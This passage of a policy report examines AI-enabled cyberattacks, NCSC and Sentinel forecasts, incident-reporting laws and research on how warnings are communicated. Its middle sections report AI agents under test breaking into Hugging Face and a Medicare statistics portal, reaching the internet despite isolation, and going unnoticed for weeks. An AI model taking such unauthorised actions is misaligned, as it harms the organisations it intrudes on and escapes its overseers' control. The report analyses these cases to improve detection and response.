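She has no reason to leave the first job until its deadline, since it is cheap and also reduces the risk from ordinary criminals. The table is more useful for the last two rows, because a manager would otherwise put off those jobs until there was news of a dangerous model. In the meantime, Haigh advises assuming that any internet-facing system that nobody can repair or monitor may already have an intruder in it.

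### What defenders did with the window in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted its first release, under Project Glasswing, so that selected defenders could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. In the announcement, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities for the same reason in September, and planned to widen access and relax some of the safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

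These programmes are better judged by the share of serious flaws fixed before an open model can find them than by the number of flaws they find. A flaw counts as fixed only once users have installed the software maker's repair. In the second half of October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called it "Black October". Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the teams responding to them were strained, and he takes this as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures do mean that people were finding and fixing flaws, but they came about six months after Mythos. By then, according to Lambert, an open model had already caught up, so the time to fix these flaws before an open model could find them had probably run out.

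Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the window hardly mattered. If Anthropic had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. By the end of October he was nervous about that claim and thought "fine" might be the wrong word, though he largely stood by it. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had had about five months to prepare, so a quiet September can't show what would have happened in April without that time. For the same reason, Anthropic would find it hard to prove that the restricted release helped.

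Governments mostly offered advice. Besides the tasks in the table, the NCSC told organisations to keep tested backups, watch continuously for intruders, and rehearse how they would isolate and recover their systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives much the same advice about automated attack tools, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of the advice was new, but organisations now needed to follow it more quickly.

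In November, seven months after Mythos, the British government also promised money. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that a planned National Cyber Shield will get an initial £60 million and a new centre for tracking vulnerabilities will get £70 million.

### The NCSC's forecasts and what happened

The NCSC has published its own forecasts, using terms such as "almost certainly" that correspond to set ranges of probability. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In a May 2025 assessment to 2027, it expected AI almost certainly to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. It also expected attackers to get better at exploiting known flaws and to need even less time to do so after a flaw became public, as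 Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC also warned of a growing divide between organisations that kept up and those that didn't.

Events have matched the forecast's general direction. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's finding that attacks using autonomous AI tools had risen noticeably since September 2026. Some of these attacks got into organisations' systems or disrupted their work. The attackers used the AI tools to find, in minutes, weak passwords and other problems that organisations had neglected for years. They didn't use new flaws, or even known flaws that nobody had repaired. This fits the warning about a divide better than the claim about known flaws, which has until 2027 to come true.

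The assessment would have been hard to get wrong because it gave no figure for how much more frequent attacks would become. Almost any increase would confirm it, and nobody can say how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC's latest annual totals don't show whether it was right either, because they cover a year that ended just before the rise in autonomous attacks. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant.

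A hospital could have concluded from the 2025 assessment that it should hurry, but not when it had to finish. Some of the NCSC's newer forecasts are easier to use because they give dates. In June 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. If that means the start of 2028, a nine-month replacement programme has to begin by the end of March 2027. In November the NCSC added that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK before 2028. That forecast can be checked at the start of 2028 if the NCSC defines "AI-powered".

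### Who gets early access, and who does the repairs

A developer that restricts access to its model has to choose who gets it first. Large software companies are a sensible choice, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including hospitals that don't have access to the model.

An organisation benefits from a repair only once it installs it, and publishing the repair also tells attackers that there was a flaw. If attackers need less and less time to exploit the flaw, as the NCSC expects, an organisation that takes weeks to install updates may be in more danger after the flaw becomes public than before. Organisations whose equipment no longer gets updates gain nothing. Energy companies, for example, still run systems that weren't designed to be connected to the internet. One consultant told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated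 sectors, where security tends to be weaker.

Defenders without early access get no head start, because they get a comparable model only when an open-weight one appears, on the same day as the attackers. Open-weight models do help them, since they are cheap and an organisation can run them on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. But a small hospital trust would still need someone who knew how to use one.

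Finding flaws faster may also achieve little when there aren't enough people to repair them. Suppose a hospital group's staff find 80 flaws a month and can repair 100, so they have no backlog. If an AI model raises the number found to 300, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 1,200 after six months. The hospitals are only slightly safer, because their staff repair 20 more flaws a month than before. They also now hold a long list of unrepaired flaws that would help an attacker who stole it.

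The model could still help a great deal if it identified which flaws were dangerous. If 30 of the 300 were serious, staff could repair all of those every month and have time for 70 others. Models can also draft repairs, though somebody has to check that a change to a hospital's software won't stop a ward from working. The autonomous attacks since September suggest that many organisations have a simpler problem, which is that their staff hadn't fixed weak passwords they didn't need a frontier model to find.

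Early access to AI models helps most at companies that make widely used software and have engineers ready to repair it. Hospitals would gain more from money for technicians and replacement equipment, which governments can provide without waiting for any AI developer. An official could ask for both, but if she can fund only one, the technicians are the better choice because they would be useful against every attacker, including those who don't use AI.

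### Why a biological schedule would differ

The formula for the latest start date also works for biological attacks, but not with the cyber figures. AISI warns that its open-weight delay applies only to cyber skills. Open models might catch up faster or more slowly in virology.

Defences against biological attacks take longer to put in place than defences against cyberattacks. An engineer can write a software fix once and send it to millions of computers the same day, while every mask, vaccine dose and air filter has to be manufactured. If a government needed five years to build vaccine plants, it would have to start almost four and a half years before the dangerous model appeared, even if the plants weren't needed until seven months after that. Forecasts of AI ability have been wrong over much shorter periods. Planners would do better to justify such plants by the risk of natural pandemics,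 and to use AI forecasts for quicker measures such as DNA screening.

Attackers would also need more time, because they would have to do laboratory work after getting advice from a model. Active Site's trial found that language models from mid-2025 didn't help novices much with that work. This could give defenders more time, but nobody knows how much more, and they would have less of it if models became better at teaching laboratory skills.

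Cyber defenders can also correct their schedules as they go. They see attacks every week, most of them minor, and can learn from them which tools criminals have and which defences fail. A biological planner may have no attacks to learn from before a serious one. A planner who starts too late may not find out until people are ill, and has no equivalent of restoring a computer system from a backup.

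## Watching for early signs and responding within days

Someone who can't predict an emergency years ahead may still notice its first signs and act on them within days. The founders of Sentinel, a small non-profit, wanted to do this by pairing a team of forecasters with an emergency response team. They based the idea partly on VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that helped Californians find unused COVID-19 vaccine when that was nobody's job.

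### How Sentinel turns news into forecasts

Sentinel's work has five steps, the last of which is still mostly a plan:

1. Software collects millions of news items a week, along with posts from Twitter and Reddit.
2. Language models sort them. For Reddit, a cheap model reads everything first and a more expensive one looks again at whatever it picks out.
3. Forecasters, several of them superforecasters, discuss what is left and estimate how likely each event is to escalate.
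4. Sentinel publishes the main events and probabilities in a weekly brief.
5. If a catastrophe looks likely enough, the forecasters alert the response team and then the public. They go on forecasting while the responders work. Sentinel set out this order on its website in 2024.

The *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* brief of 20 April 2026 (Sempere, 2026) came out soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. It reported that forecasters saw a 14% chance that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 25%. They pointed to three computer worms that had done that much damage. Three such worms in about 25 years would be a rate of 12% a year, close to their estimate, though all three date from the early 2000s, when email was still spreading.

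They also gave a 5% chance of at least $78 billion of damage. Together, the two figures imply a 9% chance of damage between $15 billion and $78 billion and a 5% chance of more, so the expected loss is at least 0.09 × $15 billion + 0.05 × $78 billion, or about $5.3 billion over the year. If an official trusts the forecasts, a measure that prevented 1% of this loss worldwide would be worth at least about $53 million a year.

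### A response team on paper

Sentinel was running on about $300,000 a year, according to its two leaders' funding appeal, *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025). It employed one junior developer and five part-time forecasters, who together cost about $85,000 and worked for below-market pay. It spent about $500 a month on language models. Its newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, seven times as many as a year earlier.

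The leaders wanted about $1.6 million and had raised $700,000. None of that was for emergency response, which they had given less attention that year because they were short of money. They listed four things the response side needed:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A system to alert volunteers and record their skills | $130,000 for development and the first year |
| A head of emergency response | $150,000 a year |
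| A fund that could pay out within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three practice drills | $45,000 |

The total is $425,000, about a quarter of the full budget. In July 2026 Sentinel still described its response team as "somewhat inactive". Its website named nine members, two of whom also ran the organisation, and said it might hire someone to lead them. The team was therefore a list of people who might help, without a leader or the money to act quickly. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* explains that Sentinel has also worked on crisis exercises run by AI, partly to improve its own response, but the team would still need a leader.

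Sentinel's leaders estimate that with full funding it would lower existential risk by 0.035 percentage points (range 0.004 to 0.11), though they acknowledge that this may be too optimistic. Nobody can check the estimate, and it assumes a budget that would pay for the responders. Without them, Sentinel's effect depends on its readers, who include staff at AI companies and in the US government. A brief can change what those readers do, but none of them has promised to act when a probability rises.

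### Hits, misses and false alarms

Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777, which is better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering "50%". But its leaders say they don't know what to compare it with, because they don't choose questions by difficulty. If 23% of the events they forecast had happened, someone who answered "23%" every time would have got about the same score. Readers would need to know how often the events occurred to tell whether the forecasters did better than this.

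Some of the forecasts are also hard to score because of their wording. In September 2025 Sentinel gave a 73% chance that the US military would strike Venezuelan land "by 2026". American forces attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026. If the deadline was the end of 2026, the attack counts and the forecast's Brier score is 0.07. If it was the start of 2026, that attack came three days too late and the score is 0.53. The forecasters also thought it slightly more likely than not that any strikes would be limited to drug-related targets, and the January attack went well beyond those. Even so, the forecast was useful because a reader in September would have learned that an attack was likely.

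The forecasters have also resisted raising alarms. In 2024 they rated the risk of mpox becoming a global catastrophe as low while it spread to new countries, and kept that rating after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Mpox didn't become a catastrophe. This counts only slightly in their favour, since so few outbreaks do that a forecaster who always said "low" would nearly always be right.

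Sentinel's record can't show how well it would do at its main task, because the record includes many forecasts about wars, elections and outbreaks but no catastrophe on the scale Sentinel was set up to detect. Its hit rate for such events can't be calculated until one happens, nor its false alarm rate until the forecasters have sounded the alarm several times.

### What AI forecasters change

In late 2025, Sentinel was spending about $6,000 a year on language models, or 7% of what it paid its forecasters. No organisation of its size could afford to pay people to read 100,000 Reddit forums, but a quick automated reading costs about 50 cents per forum, or about $50,000 to read them all once.

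AI systems can also make the forecasts. One has won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on forecasting current events that people also enter. An AI forecaster can revise thousands of probabilities whenever news arrives, whereas Sentinel's forecasters publish once a week. In an emergency that develops over a weekend, that speed matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

A tournament win is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months, but weaker evidence of skill on rare catastrophes, for the same reason that a superforecaster's record is. AI forecasters built on the same model may also make the same mistake, so agreement among ten of them could be little stronger evidence than a single forecast. Someone also has to choose the questions, and Sentinel's leaders expect their forecasters to move towards deciding what the software should look for.

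A faster forecaster still has only the information it is given. In 2026, the most useful early signs of AI agents breaking into outside systems were inside the company testing the agents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. These are the main dates, most of them from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

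| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't be able to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
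| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face handled an intrusion well. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that the company fixed the weaknesses and told law enforcement before it made the incident public. Language models helped its staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

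But Hugging Face couldn't identify the intruder, and it contained the attack while the organisation responsible was still unaware of it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI identified its models as the intruder five days after the disclosure. If the intruder had been an agent that was still trying to spread, that delay would have mattered a great deal, because only OpenAI could have switched it off at the source.

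OpenAI had its first sign more than six weeks before the intrusion, and the first alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand why the agents' actions in the tests mattered.

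The June alert shows that better monitoring alone would not have been enough. The tool worked, and staff investigated and found the right test, but no rule required them to stop it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for alarms only after the intrusion. That rule would have stopped the 27 June test unless somebody could show that it was safe.

### The Medicare portal

The second case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. This was on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time, from emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

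| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | 88 |
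| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the agent had viewed unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI said the gap between finding the incident and reporting it was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

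That explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI had a lot to check, since its review covered billions of test and training runs. But it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, before it had finished investigating, and could have done the same for Australia. One important difference is that Hugging Face had already announced a serious intrusion, while Services Australia didn't know anything had happened, so nobody was pressing OpenAI for an answer.

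The government was also slow. Its own systems hadn't detected the access, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The email then took nine days to reach his office, but that was only a tenth of the total. Monitoring the mailbox around the clock would have saved a day and a half, while a phone call from OpenAI on 12 August would have saved at least four weeks.

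### Whether anyone had forecast this

People had expected autonomous AI attackers in general. Hugging Face said the intrusion matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The NCSC had predicted more effective attacks by people using AI. In March 2026 Sentinel headlined its brief with a mystery about an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, so its forecasters were watching for odd behaviour by agents as well as criminals.

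None of these predictions gave a probability and a date for an AI company's own agents breaking into other organisations while trying to complete a task, which is what happened. Sentinel's April forecast was the most precise, but it was about damage of more than $15 billion, so an intrusion, even one with a worrying cause, doesn't count towards it if it only exposed some internal data and passwords.

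A better question would have been "Will an AI developer announce by the end of 2026 that one of its agents entered an outside organisation's systems without permission during a test?" Forecasters could have written this in the spring, because they knew that agents were getting better at hacking and that developers switched off some safeguards to measure this ability. A high probability would have given officials a reason to ask OpenAI how it isolated its tests, but not a reason to expect trouble at Hugging Face in particular.

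This question would resolve on an announcement rather than the event itself, so forecasters would also have to predict whether the company would notice and admit what had happened. OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), an automated summary on a public incident monitor, stated on 1 July that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. An agent had been in the Medicare portal 12 days earlier. People may disagree about whether that was "major", but nobody relying on public sources at the time could have taken it into account.

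### Signs that outsiders can and can't see

The two incidents left signs in different places:

| Sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Rising scores on tests of hacking skill | Anyone |
| Agents going online from tests that should have prevented it | OpenAI |
| The alerts of 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI |
| An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| An intruder in the Medicare portal | OpenAI and, with better monitoring, Services Australia |
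| Which company's model was responsible | OpenAI |

A group like Sentinel, which works from public sources, could have used only the first of these before the intrusions. It can more easily spot an epidemic, because sick people and their doctors write about symptoms. Sentinel's leaders cite an online discussion of a mosquito-borne disease in Cuba. Such a group can also find harms that AI users write about, such as psychosis linked to chatbots.

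Outside monitoring becomes more useful once someone discloses an incident. On 16 July, other companies could learn that an unidentified AI system had broken into Hugging Face, four days before anyone knew whose it was. A responder could have spent those days calling the main AI developers and asking each to check its logs. Sentinel's founders had this kind of work in mind for the team they haven't been able to fund.

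Early disclosures may also be incomplete. On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, only a few cases in which agents had used individual accounts on other services. About two weeks later, its staff had recorded the Medicare incident. An official should treat a first statement as a minimum and ask when the company will finish investigating. Outside researchers can help, but in this case they published their findings more than six weeks after the intrusion, on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

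### What the reporting laws require

Since developers hold the earliest signs, governments have begun to require them to report incidents. Three laws matter most for the companies that build frontier models:

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
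| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into two to 15 days depending on the harm |

California's reporting deadline probably didn't apply to the Medicare case. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It may also have to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the case by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. The New York law came too late for either incident.

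The European rules have a different gap. They cover models that a company has put on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's share of the incident but not the internal model's.

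The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a law that postponed parts of the AI Act, did not close this gap. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern AI used for purposes such as hiring or credit decisions. The duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models is in a separate part of the Act and already applied.

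None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare incident on time to officials in California and Brussels and still left the Australian government to find out in September. Legislators could fix this with a simpler rule. A developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner and the owner's government within, say, three days, whether or not anyone was injured or the model was for sale. Gomez and colleagues already propose that governments alert each other when a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been harmed.

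The most likely objection is that agencies would receive too many trivial reports. A company that runs billions of tests may find many small trespasses, and officials who receive hundreds of reports a week may miss a serious one. The law could let developers group minor cases into a monthly list, provided they still told each owner promptly. A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed. The incident went unnoticed for up to 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, so a law would have to require developers to monitor their tests as they run.

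### Being ready to respond

An official can shorten her own part of the delay without new laws. She can give every major AI developer a phone number that somebody answers at night and at weekends, and ask for one in return. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place partly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. She can also decide in advance who must hear about a report while it is still unconfirmed. Services Australia spent four days checking the weakness, and it could have warned the national cybersecurity bodies on the first day.

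She should also check that her responders' tools will work in an emergency. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the request contained real attack commands and looked like an attacker's. They switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which also let them keep the stolen passwords on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. A hospital could do this in an afternoon, using the records of an old attack, and would also find out whether anyone on duty knew how to run the model.

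## Why warnings are ignored and what gets them acted on

OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to the right test and then let the test continue. Governments have similarly failed to act on warnings before wars and epidemics. Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lies mainly with the people who receive warnings or the people who give them.

### Disbelieving leaders or unconvincing warnings

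Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argues in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe their intelligence services, not because the services fail to warn them. His cases include Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites similar work by Borer, Twining and Burkett, who found that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents were pursuing policies that didn't fit the warnings.

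Christoph Meyer of King's College London thinks this puts too little blame on the people giving the warnings. He and two colleagues studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 for their book *Warning about War*. Meyer (2020) reports in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that other researchers tend to overestimate how many real warnings leaders received and underestimate how hard it is to give a persuasive one.

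The two views are closer than they look, because a leader who hears many false warnings has some reason to doubt the next. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British official in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he told them they were wrong. He reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." If he put the chance of war at zero each year, his Brier score was about 0.04, which looks excellent, but the two years he missed were presumably those in which the world wars began.

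Betts also accepts that the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous. It looks clearer afterwards, when everyone knows which reports mattered.

### What a warning has to overcome

A specialist comes across few warnings in her own field, but a minister constantly hears them from every side, usually with a request for money. Betts recalls that even as a junior staff member at the US National Security Council, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. A minister who hears a warning about AI also hears warnings about hospitals, pensions and war, and hears from experts who say the danger from AI is exaggerated.

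Ministers also learn to ask what the person warning them stands to gain. Meyer cites reporting that American officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they suspected the sources were politically biased about China. Companies that warn about their own AI models face a similar problem, since announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra was more credible than a statement alone would have been, because the company stopped some of its work at the same time.

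Meyer found that effective warners tend to have met the decision-makers before, have a good record, know what those people care about and share their broad political outlook. They are also willing to risk their careers. A shared outlook has nothing to do with whether a warning is true, so a government that listens mainly to like-minded experts will miss some good warnings. An official has more control over whether she already knows the decision-makers, and can get to know the minister's advisers before she has anything alarming to tell them.

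Many warnings are too vague to act on. British scientists have faced criticism for not saying clearly in early 2020 how many people might die from Covid. Imperial College London's model of the epidemic had more influence, and Meyer thinks this was partly because it showed how deaths might change under different policies. But someone who recommends a politically impossible policy can lose credibility. British officials at first thought a lockdown inconceivable and so didn't examine it in depth, although the country ended up having one. An adviser may therefore need to include one option the minister will dislike and explain what would make it necessary.

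Leaders also judge a new danger by the last one they remember. European officials had influenza in mind when COVID-19 arrived, while many Asian governments had planned for more dangerous viruses. In 2001, governments acted early against ethnic conflict in Macedonia partly because they remembered the recent war in Kosovo.

There is little evidence for another common explanation, that leaders get more blame for a visible over-reaction than for doing nothing. Meyer notes that many officials in 2020 still remembered accusations that Britain had over-reacted to swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than expected. But in 2020 people accused American and British leaders of recklessly ignoring warnings, so leaders also get plenty of blame for doing nothing once disaster strikes.

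The odds of being blamed may influence a minister more than the amount of blame. If a threat has a 2% chance of occurring, a minister who pays for a defence will seem to have wasted the money 98% of the time, and one who doesn't will seem negligent 2% of the time. Even if voters punished both mistakes equally, she would be 49 times as likely to be punished for acting as for not acting, although acting might be the right decision under the cost-loss rule. Requiring her to publish her reasons for refusing to act would make inaction visible too.

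### Probabilities lost in words

A forecast can also lose its meaning on the way to the minister, when somebody turns the number into words. British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary to limit this. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out what each term means:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
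| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use the words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look more precise than it is. The scale, called the probability yardstick, also discourages them from writing that something "might" happen without saying how likely it is. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A confidence rating would be useful for AI forecasts too. Planners should treat a 5% forecast based on a panel's judgement differently from one based on decades of flood records, and the rating would show them how well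 supported each forecast is.

The yardstick makes some forecasts easier to check. When the NCSC calls AI-powered ransomware before 2028 "highly likely", it means a probability of about 80–90%. But Peter Haigh's "perhaps likely", about AI models breaking into British company networks, isn't a term on the scale, so readers have to guess what probability he meant.

The yardstick is too coarse for catastrophes because most of the forecasts that matter fall into its lowest band, so planners need the numbers as well. An analyst would call both a 1% and a 5% chance of an attack on hospitals "remote", although only the 5% chance exceeds the hospital programme's 2% threshold. The same term would apply to both the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

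### Experiments on words and numbers

Readers often misunderstand probability words even when they could look up the definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The researchers then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the answer would score 53%, because the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

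The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, as did a pop-up box. Wintle and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which people opened such a table only about one time in eight. Numbers may work as well without the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, by Mandel and Irwin, describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which ranges alone also produced better agreement than words alone.

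People can understand a probability without acting on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the common fear that numbers make weak evidence look strong and so push leaders into rash action. They gave 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, hypothetical decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain place, and others that the chance was 65%. The officials then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for the mission and for waiting to learn more.

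If anything, the numbers made people more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A sample of 1,458 members of the public also became less willing to act. In the other group of officials, who considered three different missions, overall support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily have been chance.

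This is reassuring for anyone worried about reckless raids, but less so for someone trying to get a precaution approved. Acting was the risky choice in the experiment, whereas waiting may be the risky choice after a warning about AI. If numbers make a minister want more information, they could delay the defence. The hostage case doesn't show whether a minister would act or wait, so the advice should state the harm a delay would cause as well as the probability.

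Giving a probability as a number can help or hurt a forecaster's reputation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in experiments that forecasters who had given a low probability to something that then happened kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words were more credible. Most warnings of catastrophe give a low probability to an event that doesn't happen, so a forecaster who cares about her reputation may have a reason to avoid numbers.

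Collins and Mandel also found that words convey a recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A minister who reads "remote chance" may take it as advice to do nothing, even if the analyst meant only that the probability was below 5%.

Expressing uncertainty in numbers can make a shaky estimate look firm, at least for statistics about the present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, readers who saw the uncertainty described in words rated that uncertainty at 4.54 on average, compared with 3.70 for those who saw it in numbers. Readers who saw numbers rated it no higher than people who were shown no uncertainty at all. The effect was smaller for statements about the future. An official can guard against this false impression of certainty by giving the range in brackets with a confidence rating next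 to it, as in "a remote chance (1–3%), low confidence".

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

Many officials expect people to stop listening if they are warned too often. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) supports this, reporting that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

The research is less clear on American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which were false alarms in one five-year period. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, note that theory predicts a weaker response after false alarms but that researchers had found little evidence of one. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, still described the research on accuracy and public response as inconclusive. Some findings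 link false alarms to people's behaviour. In the south-eastern states, however, the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether residents took shelter, possibly because residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Ministers and generals are more likely to remember who was wrong last time. Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October of that year, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in disputes with intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he could no longer persuade his colleagues. Betts took this account from another scholar, Michael Handel. It is a single case, but it resembles an official's dealings with a minister more closely than a tornado siren does.

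An official can reduce the damage by telling the minister in advance how many false alarms to expect. If she issues a warning whenever the probability reaches 10%, about nine in ten will be false alarms even if her probabilities are accurate. Assuming the events are independent, five warnings in a row would all be false alarms 59% of the time, and 20 in a row 12% of the time. The minister would therefore have no reason to stop listening to her after five false alarms in a row, but would have reason to check her forecasts after 20. The UCL Warning Research Centre also finds that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism, which supports publishing why each warning was issued and why it ended.

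### Advice that is ready for a decision

Betts doubted that governments could fix these problems by reorganising. He thought most popular remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always analysing the worst case, either took more time than leaders have or created new problems. A useful remedy should therefore take little of a minister's time.

In February 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, launched an open competition to turn forecasts into advice for a minister. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts, with reasons, about events in the next 18 to 24 months. They covered the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investment, autonomous weapons, and biological threats involving language models. Entrants chose one forecast and explained where they disagreed with it. They then set out up to three options, with the costs, risks and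 method of each, and recommended one.

The organiser provided a four-page template modelled on what British ministers receive. The competition drew 29 submissions, including one on preventing deaths from an outbreak linked to language models and another on India's exposure to a crash in the semiconductor market. The judges had experience in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy.

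The organiser, who has worked on policy advice, designed the format for an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In the Swift Centre's report on the results, he divides a government decision into eight stages:

1. Somebody identifies an issue.
2. Campaigners, researchers or companies draw attention to it.
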